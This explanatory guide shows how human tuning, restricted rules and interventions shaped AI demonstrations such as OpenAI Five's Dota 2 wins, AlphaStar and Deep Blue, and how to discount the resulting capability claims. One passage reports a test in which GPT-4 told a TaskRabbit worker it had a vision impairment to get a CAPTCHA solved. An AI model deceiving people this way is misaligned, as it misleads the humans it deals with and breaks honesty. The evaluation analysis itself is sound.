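# Human tuning, restrictions and intervention in landmark AI demonstrations: how to find, disclose and discount them

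## Where people enter an AI demonstration

An AI *demonstration* is a public showing that an AI system did something, usually once or a few times. For example, on 13 April 2019 OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions of the video game Dota 2, by two games to none. Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, and each player normally starts by picking a character, or hero, from a pool of 117. In this match the pool held only the 17 heroes the program could play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), OpenAI's paper on the system, reports that the team also removed several items from the game and scripted by hand the order in which the program's heroes bought their equipment.

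OG still lost to a very strong opponent, but the conditions of the match change what a reader may conclude from it. A *capability claim* is a statement, drawn from a demonstration, about what a system can do. "An AI beat the world champions at Dota 2" is a capability claim, and so is "an AI beat the world champions at a cut-down Dota 2". The match supports only the second, narrower claim. A reader who moves from the broad claim to the narrow one applies a *discount*, which means weakening or narrowing a claim because of how people obtained the result.

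### Four points of entry

People can shape a result before the run, in the rules, during the run, and afterwards, when they select, grade and announce.

Before a run, people build and adjust the system. Human *tuning* means adjusting a system for a particular task or opponent, either before a run or between runs. The IBM team behind Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, put its most extensive opening preparation into the lines it expected Kasparov to play. None of the Kasparov-specific preparation came up in the match, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between people and game-playing programs. Documented tuning can therefore contribute nothing to the result. Present-day systems usually also need a *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software around a model (tools, memory, prompts,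 helper programs) that lets it act on a task. A language model on its own produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into clicks and commands.

A *restriction* is a change that people make to the normal rules or scope of a task so that the system can attempt it or a contest seems fair. A restriction that disadvantages only one side, whether the machine or the human opponent, is a *handicap*. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The pool of 17 heroes applied to both teams, but the machine had trained on exactly that version of the game, while the human professionals normally played the full one.

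An *intervention* is anything a person does during the run that changes what the system does or keeps it going. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. They intervened five times, but only one intervention made up for a failing of the agent, which had lost track of some login credentials. Apple's policies or a software crash forced the other four. Counting all five would understate the agent's *autonomy*, meaning how much of the task it did without intervention. Counting only one depends on a judgement about whose fault the crash was, as the researchers note.

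Afterwards, people decide what to show and how to score it. *Selection* means choosing which attempts, problems or outputs to report after seeing some of the results. Scoring can matter just as much. After the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play its program for four days and reported that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues explain in a footnote that 3,140 of the 7,215 wins were games that the human players had abandoned. Only because of that footnote can readers calculate that the win rate without those games is still 99.0%, so the scoring rule made almost no difference here.

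*Elicitation* is the effort people put into getting the best performance out of a system, through tools, prompts, budget and repeated tries. It is legitimate, and it is necessary for finding a system's *upper bound*, the best it can do under favourable conditions. But readers can mistake the upper bound for the usual performance. Kapoor and colleagues say of their own method that when the chance of success is low, a single success may show that something is feasible but reveal very little about the next attempt.

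### What "hidden" can mean

When the public doesn't hear about human help in an AI demonstration, the people who ran it have usually disclosed that help somewhere. They may have described it in the technical paper but left it out of the announcement, or they may have disclosed it openly and others dropped it when repeating the claim. Much less often, they never disclosed it at all.

Accounts of the Dota 2 match went wrong in both of these more innocent ways. OpenAI (2019) opened its announcement by calling the program the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game. The announcement mentions the 17 heroes far down the page, in a passage about training. It omits the missing items and scripted purchases, which were described in a paper eight months later. Martyn Landi's story for the news site TechCentral quoted the announcement at length, including the 45,000 years of practice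 games, but mentioned no restrictions. Yet Firstpost's *OpenAI's five-bot team hands Dota 2 world champions, team OG* (2019) had told readers the day after the match that special rules barred certain items and allowed only a fraction of the heroes.

Undisclosed conditions are harder to illustrate, since they leave no record until someone reports them. In 2023 OpenAI published, alongside its model GPT-4, a short account of a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it turned to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it had a vision impairment. Joseph Cox, reporting for Vice, relayed the account, including its last line, in which the human provides the results.

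The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* later gave a fuller account. The prompt had instructed the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The browsing tool did not exist yet, so a researcher clicked and typed as the model directed. When the model encountered a new CAPTCHA and proposed to hand it to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that reasoning with a line to the effect that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The attempt failed because the last puzzle timed out. The model did come up with the lie about eyesight itself, so the claim that GPT-4 would deceive a person in the course of a task needs hardly any discount. The claim that it devised and completed the scheme by itself is false. The researchers had an honest reason for helping, which was to see capabilities just beyond what the model could manage unaided.

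Fraud is the exception among celebrated results. Usually, the developers documented a condition of the demonstration somewhere, but it didn't reach the public. Canaan and colleagues describe a similar gap around Deep Blue, whose designers kept speculation out of their paper while a magazine writer imagined machines that might achieve consciousness. Canaan and colleagues chose their examples by hand and warn that the sample isn't representative, so it's unclear how common the pattern is. Still, it is a reason to read the technical paper before suspecting the laboratory of fraud.

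### Errors in both directions

Human help makes a system look stronger than it is, while other conditions, such as a cap on click speed, a ban on tools or a small budget, make it look weaker. These conditions get less attention, perhaps because they rarely make headlines. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, except for the areas the game hides from every player. Before a live match, its developers changed it so that it had to move a camera around, as a human does, and it lost. Canaan and colleagues interpret the change as an attempt at fairness. One live match can't show how much of the loss was due to the camera, but any report of either result should include the rules that applied.

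Safeguards now have the same effect on tests of language models. When independent evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, its filters screened every prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in Anthropic's own apps an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts instead. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

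Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models in September, explains that refusals lowered scores on several biological-weapons tests. For those tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. Whether overstating or understating a system's ability does more harm depends on who uses the result. An inflated claim harms a hospital that buys a diagnostic system because of it, but a safety team that clears a dangerous model because the model refused to attempt a test has probably made a worse mistake.

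### From performance to competence

Even readers who know every condition of a demonstration still have to infer what the system can do in general from what it did. People habitually credit a machine with the competence that a human would need for the same performance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this habit in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the person knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions.

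Restrictions matter more for machines than for people. A Dota 2 professional who wins with 17 heroes will cope with an eighteenth. OpenAI spent several weeks training its program on pools of up to 25 heroes, but by the time of the match its play with the added heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of players, well short of professional level. Berner and colleagues concede that beating the champions once "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players can come up with.

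Brooks's example is out of date, since any leading model of 2026 can answer the Frisbee questions. A general model's success at one task is also better evidence about related tasks than Deep Blue's chess was. But such a model can still be strong at one task and weak at another in combinations that would be unusual in a person. Kapoor and colleagues, surveying recent long-running tests, found agents that stay on course through very long programming jobs but break down on work that requires looking at a screen, where the tasks they can sustain are ten to a hundred times shorter. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A person who could write the software for such a test would normally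 have some idea of what was worth testing.

Brooks observed in a later post that most successful AI deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence compensates for the system's flaws. An onlooker who does not notice the human will credit the machine with that person's contribution.

### Why single demonstrations now carry so much weight

Benchmarks, the large standard tests developers use to compare models, avoid some of these problems. Every system faces the same tasks, a program grades the answers, and hundreds of questions leave less room for a lucky run. But benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best systems score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and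 those curated by experts held up better. Whether the test data were public made no difference, which is surprising if leaked answers are the main cause of saturation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes new benchmarks as "regularly introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated."

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 assesses whether the model could automate AI research, a danger the company has promised to watch for. Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of the company's automated tests for this, so it did not run them. It relied most on its staff's daily experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them. It also considered the trend in an index that combines many benchmarks, and an outside assessment in which METR ran a small number of tests over ten working days. Anthropic says it is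 less confident in its conclusion than it was in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Governments have the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that serves them as an evidence base, describes current methods of evaluating what models can do and how they tend to behave as unreliable, and reports a gap between results in testing and results in the world. Even if testing were reliable, the average score on a tidy test would be the wrong measure for a ministry that wants early warning, because what one well-equipped agent manages today, with a generous budget and a person to clear obstacles, many agents may soon manage alone. Kapoor and colleagues,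 several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this argument for running small numbers of long, messy, real-world trials.

The argument for such trials is good, but they allow human help by design, they often consist of a single run, and the people who ran them usually write the only account. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the published examples and found that almost every one lacked at least one thing a reader would need to decide how far to discount the result: a clear statement of what the trial measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or the cost reported alongside the result.

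## Finding the rules: what game-playing systems were allowed

Contests between people and machines rarely use the ordinary rules, so the first step in judging one is to list how the rules differed. A table with three columns is enough: the normal rule, the rule used in the contest, and the side that the change helped. Most entries in the last column will be "machine", "human" or "neither", but some changes help both sides in different ways, and "unclear" is better than a guess when the net effect isn't known.

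Rules also change between matches, so any list of them needs a date. OpenAI changed the conditions of its Dota 2 games several times between June 2018 and April 2019, and Berner and colleagues list the restrictions for each major match in an appendix. Someone who applies the rules from a summer 2018 news story to the win over OG will discount that win for restrictions OpenAI had already dropped.

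### Seven ways for a contest to be uneven

Canaan and colleagues sort the usual complaints about such contests into seven dimensions of fairness. *Input* fairness means that both sides receive the same information in the same form. A human StarCraft II player sees one part of the map at a time on a screen, while AlphaStar received a list of units with their positions and damage. *Output* fairness means that both sides act through the same means, with comparable speed and precision. A program that sends commands straight to the game never misclicks. Researchers planning a soccer match between robots and humans have written rules under which robots should not run much faster than a person can and should communicate only through sounds that people can hear.

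*Experience* is the amount of practice, such as OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice games. *Knowledge* is what other people have compiled, such as a book of chess openings, or the professional games from which the first AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned. It also includes knowledge of the opponent, and Garry Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games. *Compute* is the amount of calculation each side can do. A chess program that searches ahead can try out moves as if on a spare board, which tournaments do not let people bring. Compute has no good unit, since watts, positions examined and dollars all give different comparisons.

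*Psychological* fairness concerns factors such as fear and fatigue, which Ke Jie, a Go champion who lost to AlphaGo, called possibly the weakest part of human beings. *Common sense* is the one dimension that usually favoured people. A person playing an unfamiliar video game correctly guesses that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire. Canaan and colleagues had in mind programs trained on a single game, whereas a general language model today starts a new game with much of this knowledge.

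Human sport mainly regulates the first two dimensions, through weight classes and doping bans, and treats the others as part of a player's skill. Spectators admire a chess player who calculates further ahead or stays calmer, but object to the same advantages in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair. If the organisers of a chess match give the human the machine's aids, starting with opening tables, then spare boards, then a search program, the human ends up passing on moves from the same algorithm that plays the other side. If they take aids away from the machine instead, there is no natural place to stop, because a critic can describe any technique a program uses as mere calculation, and no win would ever count. Only an opponent with a human body and a human history would satisfy everyone.

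The conclusion is right, but it also applies to contests between two humans. No two players have had the same teachers, practice or nerves, yet nobody infers that championships are meaningless. Canaan and colleagues argue that success at one game can't establish human-level intelligence, not that contests with machines are meaningless. The reader needs to know only which dimensions affect the claim being made. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, which has no bearing on whether it plays Go better than a champion. But whether a StarCraft program has to use a mouse matters a good deal to the claim that it out-thinks professionals, because they are limited partly by how accurately they can click.

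The seven dimensions compare the players but don't cover whether they were playing the normal game. The soccer researchers call this "preserving the essence of the game", meaning that if the robots win, most people should agree that they won at soccer. Dota 2 shows why the checklist needs an eighth line for this.

### OpenAI Five: the restrictions and how they changed

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one against one. In August 2017 it beat Danil Ishutin, a former world champion known as Dendi, on stage at The International, the game's biggest annual tournament. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), reported a win "under standard tournament rules". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* objected that the conditions heavily favoured the bot, since the match had one player a side instead of five and both used the same hero, Shadow Fiend. Both descriptions are accurate. Some tournaments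 do hold one-against-one matches, and OpenAI added no simplifications of its own, but one-against-one is a much smaller game than the five-a-side version for which Dota 2 is famous.

A follow-up post, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), gives details that the announcement lacks. The program received its information through an interface for bots, chose its purchases from a few dozen combinations that people had approved, and acted about as often as a human does. But OpenAI (2018) put its reaction time at 67 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of the time a person needs to respond to something on a screen, and acknowledged that such differences mattered most in the one-against-one game.

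One of the professionals who lost to OpenAI's Dota 2 bot called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at the tournament play more than 1,000 games against it, using any trick they liked. The game's publisher had offered 50 prizes for beating it, and according to htxt.co.za all of them were claimed that night. One trick was to lure the computer-controlled foot soldiers, called creeps, into an endless chase while the bot's defensive tower slowly fell. The professionals had mostly played normal Dota 2, which the bot had practised, so their few games revealed less about its flaws than the thousand games against people trying to break it.

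The five-a-side program followed in June 2018 with many restrictions. Both teams had to use the same five heroes. Nobody could place wards, which reveal parts of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward. Invisibility and several items were also banned. OpenAI conceded that wards and Roshan were central to professional play, and explained that most restrictions were parts of the game it had not yet built into the system. In July OpenAI lifted the bans on wards and Roshan, let the teams choose different heroes from a pool of 18, and lengthened the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds.

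One important change to the game remained. Normally a team shares a single courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes, and the enemy can kill it. In these matches every hero had its own invulnerable courier. The rule applied to both teams but suited the program far better. A constant supply of healing items let its heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat, and OpenAI later credited the extra couriers with producing the program's high-pressure style.

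Under these rules, the program won a best-of-three on 5 August 2018 against strong players, four of whom had played professionally. Before a game, the teams take turns picking heroes. The program could estimate its chance of winning from the opening moment of a game, so the engineers had it evaluate all 11 million possible match-ups and search them for the best pick (OpenAI, 2018). After the picks for the first game, it estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even, and it won in under 22 minutes. For an extra third game, the audience gave the program a deliberately bad set of heroes. It estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost.

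Hero selection can come close to deciding a game, and a small pool made an exhaustive search possible. The 17 heroes allowed in the match against OG give 4,900,896 match-ups, while the full 117 would give about 22 quadrillion. The restriction removed a hundred heroes the program had not mastered and also let it choose its picks from a precomputed table. When OG made its first pick, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. A better search method might handle the full pool, but the restriction meant OpenAI did not need one.

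### A loss and a win under similar rules

At The International in August 2018 the program lost both its games, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese star players. The opponents were much better than those it had beaten earlier that month, each team again had a single vulnerable courier, and the program no longer picked its own heroes. OpenAI wrote that a third party supplied the line-ups, while The Register (2018) reported that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on them to keep the sides balanced.

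The program had trained with a single courier for only six days, so the rule change is an obvious possible cause of its defeats. OpenAI did not believe the change was responsible, and the match list in Berner and colleagues' paper gives some support for that view. Two weeks earlier, the program had lost two of three private games to the professional Team Secret, even though it had the extra couriers and chose its own heroes.

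After The International the couriers stayed normal, and the program won every game on the list, ten in private against three professional teams and then two against OG. Three of the private wins used the line-ups from The International, so the program's skill at picking heroes can't explain the whole improvement. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training. The later matches kept most of the rules under which the program had lost, so the wins are good evidence that the system itself improved, at least with a small hero pool.

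### What the program saw, and what people scripted for it

Against OG, the program received data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen. For each of its heroes, it got about 16,000 values 7.5 times a second, including the distance to every visible unit and the time left on each spell effect. A human has to click on units one at a time for some of this and judge the rest by eye. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame of the training games would have multiplied the computing needed. They believe the data feed did not bias the comparison with humans much, but they report no experiment measuring its effect. The feed also left out some things a human can see. For part of 2018, it omitted the areas where one hero's spell rains shrapnel, and the program learned to walk out of them in response to its falling health.

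The reaction delay was partly a way to save computing power, though it looks like a concession to human opponents. OpenAI let the game run on while the network worked out its next action, so the program responded to a surprise after 167 to 267 milliseconds, 217 on average. People take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory studies and are probably slower in the middle of a match, so the program kept a small advantage in speed and a larger one in consistency. Mike Cook, an AI researcher whom Canaan and colleagues cite, noticed in the 2018 matches that even with a near-human delay, the program interrupted spells and combined attacks with timing that seemed beyond people.

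Besides purchases, hand-written rules controlled the order in which heroes learned their abilities, which items they kept ready for use, and what the courier did. OpenAI's 2018 public statement that the system learned entirely by playing against itself was therefore untrue for these parts of the game. Berner and colleagues thank a player named Michael Cohen for "guides and builds".

The scripts supplied human expertise and spared the program some difficult learning. When OpenAI first let the program decide whether to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, it chose worse than the script had. But Berner and colleagues think it would eventually have played better without the scripts, and say they left them in because the program was already superhuman. The scripts weaken the claim that the program taught itself Dota 2 much more than the claim that it could beat OG at the restricted game.

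### The team that won ten in a row

At least one news site misreported the 99.4% win rate from the public games. GamesBeat's headline, *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, presented a share of games as a share of players. The article also gave the number of wins as 4,075, which leaves out the games the humans abandoned, although the percentage includes them. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 won at least once, so about 99.1% never did.

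All these percentages are high, but they are a poor guide to how the program would do against a determined opponent. Canaan and colleagues mention a team that beat it ten times in a row, close to a quarter of its 42 losses. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains how that could happen. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so a team that found a winning plan could simply repeat it. This rule favoured the humans, because a human team would have changed its approach after the second or third loss. Companies often deploy software this way too, with the same fixed version facing everyone. A buyer worried about sabotage would therefore care more about the result against one team with a good plan than about the average over thousands of casual opponents.

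### AlphaStar: ten wins, several agents, one race

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players choose one of three races, each requiring its own strategies. In private matches in December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. Korzekwa (2019) reconstructed the conditions in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for the research group AI Impacts. Both sides played the Protoss race in every game. MaNa specialised in Protoss, but TLO normally played another race, so the five wins against TLO should be discounted more.

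AlphaStar also had a less obvious advantage, which was that the two men faced a different version of it in every game. DeepMind had trained hundreds of versions against each other, with incentives to favour different units, and chose the strongest. Counting the live rematch, the professionals met eleven of them. A human who loses the first game of a series usually learns something for the second, but here the next opponent had different habits. This advantage is easy to miss in a score of ten to nothing.

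The version of AlphaStar that lost the live game to MaNa in January 2019 differed from the versions that had beaten him in both its camera and its training time. It had trained for only half as long, about the same as the versions that had beaten TLO. In DeepMind's internal tournament, those versions lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. MaNa had also found a way to exploit the live version's poor handling of its units. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. If so, the loss is poor evidence that AlphaStar was never any good.

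### Three ways to count speed

Professional StarCraft players issue hundreds of commands a minute, and spectators argued over whether AlphaStar had won by sheer speed. DeepMind had limited how fast the program could act, and the simplest measure, average actions per minute, seems to show that it did not win that way. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270. AlphaStar's peak rate, measured over five seconds, was also lower, at 495 to MaNa's 615.

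Korzekwa checked the recording of the game to see what the actions were at each player's peak. MaNa's came early on, when he was flicking back and forth between two groups of his own units without giving them any orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when it was giving precise commands to individual units. To show how little a raw count can mean, Korzekwa played two games against the computer, one normally and one with as many pointless actions as he could manage. His rate rose from 50 to 130, and he did about equally well in both.

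The effective rate is more useful because it counts only the actions that do something, but it is hard to measure because a person has to judge which actions those are. Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals and found that they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat. He found none who clearly exceeded about 450 without useless actions. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, with no wasted commands. One human had won a professional match without going above 215 in any fight that Korzekwa measured. His sample is small and he says that he is no expert at the game, but the gap is so wide that even fairly large errors would not close it. AlphaStar's speed probably had a substantial effect on those results, even though its average rate was lower than its opponent's.

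Later in 2019 DeepMind put a new version on the game's European ranking system, where it played anonymously against people who had agreed that they might face it. This version had to use the camera, and DeepMind consulted professionals on its speed limits. In the replays Korzekwa checked, it peaked at about 380 actions per minute, outside combat. Anonymity was also a rule difference, because people who don't know they are playing a machine won't look for its weaknesses. Players who worked out what they had faced still found weaknesses, such as walling itself into its own base or keeping on with a failing plan.

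DeepMind described the finished system in Nature in October 2019. The cap was now 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, which comes closer to limiting effective speed than a cap on the average would. (This figure can't be compared directly with the ones above, because one AlphaStar action can select units, give an order and name a target, which the game's counter may record as three actions.) The program could now play all three races and reached Grandmaster rank with each, above 99.8% of ranked players. That is an excellent result on much fairer terms, but a more modest one than ten straight wins over professionals would suggest. Based on the early ladder games, Korzekwa guessed that the program would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

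### Should a fast machine have to slow down?

Some people think slowing AlphaStar down was misguided. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that DeepMind was building techniques for complex real-world problems, so it was good that the program had found a strategy that exploited its advantages. Canaan and colleagues partly agree. A system that manages a power grid, for example, should react as fast as it can and use all the data it has, and there would be no reason to slow it down to be fair to a human operator.

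Korzekwa takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that everyone already knows computers are quick, and that people want such a match to show whether AI can make better decisions. Each side is right about a different claim. If the claim is that a system can beat people at some task, its speed is part of how it wins and is no reason to discount the result. But wins achieved through superhuman control of units in battle are poor evidence that a system plans better than people do, so a proper test of that claim includes a speed cap.

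Huang's argument, however, applies to a real task only if the machine can act there as directly as it did in the game. AlphaStar could give perfect orders because the game accepted commands as unit names and coordinates. An agent that has to work through an ordinary website, or move a physical arm, would lose much of that advantage. So "speed is a capability" is a good reason not to penalise a fast system, but a reader should first check that the task allows similarly direct control. The opposite mistake is to test a system under a speed cap chosen for fairness and then report the score as the most it can do.

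### The rules of the OG match, filled in

The table applies the method to OpenAI Five's two wins over OG in April 2019. The rows can't be added up like points, because the limited hero pool narrows the claim on its own, while nerves don't affect whether the program can win.

| What differed | Normal professional game | Match against OG | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes (the game itself) | 117 to choose from | 17 | Machine: it had trained for this pool and could compute every match-up |
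| Items (the game itself) | All available | None that let a player control several units at once | Machine, probably: OG lost options that the program could not handle |
| Courier (the game itself) | One per team, and it can die | The same; OpenAI had dropped the extra couriers in August 2018 | Neither |
| Information (input) | A screen, plus clicks to inspect units | About 16,000 values at every step | Machine, apart from small gaps in the data |
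| Commands (output) | Mouse and keyboard | Sent directly to the game | Machine |
| Reactions (output) | About 250 milliseconds in the laboratory, probably more in play | 217 milliseconds on average | Machine, slightly |
| Purchases, abilities, inventory, courier control (knowledge) | Players decide | Hand-written rules | Unclear: borrowed expertise, but perhaps a lower ceiling |
| Practice (experience) | A playing career | About 45,000 years of games against itself | Machine |
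| Choosing heroes (compute) | Judgement and memory | Search through a precomputed table | Machine |
| Nerves and fatigue (psychological) | Both teams have them | Only OG had them | Machine |
| Making sense of an unfamiliar opponent (common sense) | Both teams can | Only OG could reason about it from outside the game | Human, though two games left little time to use it |

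## Tracing human tuning before and between runs

The rules of a contest don't cover how people prepared the contestants. The next task is to find out who adjusted the system, what they adjusted it for, and whether other people can use the version demonstrated. Deep Blue is a good case to learn from because its builders have described their work in unusual detail and its opponent accused them of cheating, so a reader can compare what the rules allowed with what he alleged.

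### How grandmasters taught Deep Blue

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Before the rematch, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the machine's chess chips and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on it full time. The new version examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the old one, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought that tuning by Benjamin and others had also played an important part in the win, and Deep Blue's builders agree.

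A chess program searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula called the evaluation function. People wrote Deep Blue's largely by hand. Murray Campbell, who spent most of his time on it, described the work to museum curator Spicer (2006) in *Oral History of Murray Campbell*. The chips could recognise a few thousand patterns on the board in 1996 and about 8,000 in 1997. The team first gave the patterns values off the top of their heads, then adjusted them after watching the machine play. Commercial programs were by then too weak to expose its faults, so the team needed grandmasters. One of them, Benjamin, played against the machine every day and sent notes on suspicious moves, including moves it had considered for only an instant. Campbell then had to work out whether the fault lay in the search, the values or Benjamin's judgement.

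In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu, the chip designer, traces one change to Deep Blue from an adviser's remark to its effect in a game. Beginners learn to put a rook on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way. The adviser, Benjamin, pointed out that it can be better to line up pieces behind a file that is still closed and keep the option of opening it. Hsu built a bonus for this into the new chip. In game two, Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a closed file, and Kasparov had to keep defending against a breakthrough, which Hsu thinks drained him. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that few people shown that game would have guessed which side was the computer, and one reason is that a human had supplied the idea.

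Just before the match, automatic tuning indicated that Deep Blue should give more weight to king safety. The team raised those values so far that the program could no longer distinguish a badly exposed king from a hopelessly exposed one. Hsu blamed this for some dubious play in game one, but the same high values helped the program win game six.

Deep Blue did beat Kasparov, but this evidence weakens the popular explanation that it won by raw calculation and rules out the idea that it worked out grandmaster strategy for itself.

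### Preparation for one opponent

Deep Blue also took its first moves from a stored opening book. In their 2002 technical paper, Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu describe a book of about 4,000 positions, which Benjamin and three other grandmasters made by hand. The team chose a repertoire before each game and could put last-minute changes in a small extra book. Another book, generated automatically, gave bonuses to moves that grandmasters had played often and successfully.

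Campbell told Spicer that he would have advised Kasparov to avoid standard openings, because the team had prepared for the ones Kasparov usually played. Kasparov did largely avoid them, so those lines went unused, but this left him playing unfamiliar positions. In game six he chose a defence he rarely used, and his seventh move allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for a pawn and attack his king. Other programs of the time handled the resulting position badly because they won back a pawn and let the attack lapse. Deep Blue kept attacking, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

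Accounts differ on who chose the sacrifice. Hsu told Spicer that the team had come across the exact position about two months earlier, that a grandmaster had examined it, and that the machine's own evaluation already favoured the attacker. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmaster advisers, said in 2009 that the team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov later said that he had expected the knight to retreat, and that the immediate capture showed him someone had entered the move beforehand (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*).

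If the move came from the book, a person made the most important decision of the match. That would be within the rules, since human players also memorise openings, but it would weaken the claim that the machine found a brilliant sacrifice. The program still had to evaluate the rest of the attack correctly. Hsu thought the 1996 version would have lost from the same position, and after the match a strong player beat the commercial programs from that position. Game six is therefore better evidence of what a year of tuning achieved than of what computers in general could do in 1997.

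Some of the preparation targeted Kasparov's psychology more than his openings. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, lists methods of disguising the computer's strategy among the improvements for the rematch. Campbell told Spicer that the team had considered having Deep Blue answer every move within seconds, so that Kasparov could never get up from the board. They expected the pressure on him to outweigh the loss in playing strength, but did not dare to try it.

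### What the rules allowed and what Kasparov alleged

The match rules let the team alter the program between games. After the 1996 match, Campbell told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that they had left it alone that year because they could not test a change properly in so short a time. In 1997 they did change it. Near the end of game one, in a losing position, Deep Blue made an inexplicable rook move that lost at once. Hsu's memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*, attributes the move to a bug that had troubled the team for over a month and had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. Hoane fixed the bug on the night of game one.

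The bug's effect on Kasparov is disputed. Campbell told the radio producer Foo (2014), for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, his theory that Kasparov's team searched the random move for a hidden purpose and came away overestimating the machine. Kasparov replied through an aide, Mig Greengard, that this was ridiculous and that the move had not affected him. In Greengard's own account, Deep Blue declined a trap in game two that computers normally fell into, and Kasparov then stopped trusting his understanding of the machine and resigned a position he could have drawn.

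Kasparov's accusation arose from the move with which Deep Blue avoided the trap. He believed that any computer would have used its queen to win a pawn, but Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move that cut off his counterplay. After game three, he publicly suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for it. According to ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the allegation was that a grandmaster, presumably a leading rival, was behind the bishop move.

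The best evidence against human intervention is the machine's log, which Hyatt reproduced on a chess forum in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* Deep Blue preferred the queen move until it had searched eleven levels deep. Then the score of that move dropped, and the bishop move replaced it a little over three minutes into the search. Years later, Hyatt gave the same position to Crafty, a chess program he had written, and saw it make the same switch. A determined sceptic could doubt the log because IBM produced it, but anyone can repeat Hyatt's test with an ordinary chess program. The psychologist Chabris (2002) also wrote, in *A Match for All Seasons*, that he had been in the control room throughout the match and that no human had intervened.

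IBM could have settled the matter much sooner by publishing the logs. During the match it agreed to print and seal them but did not promise to hand them over, and it released them only after retiring the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017). Until then, even experts had to guess. Schaeffer and Plaat, defending the machine in 1997, explained the bishop move correctly but said it had taken about 15 minutes.

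One claim of misconduct comes from inside the team. Illescas said in 2009 that IBM had given Kasparov a Russian-speaking security guard, which let the team learn what Kasparov told his assistants after games. Using that information to tune the machine would go beyond anything the rules of chess provide for. The claim rests on one adviser's recollection twelve years later, and it has no bearing on whether a person chose the moves.

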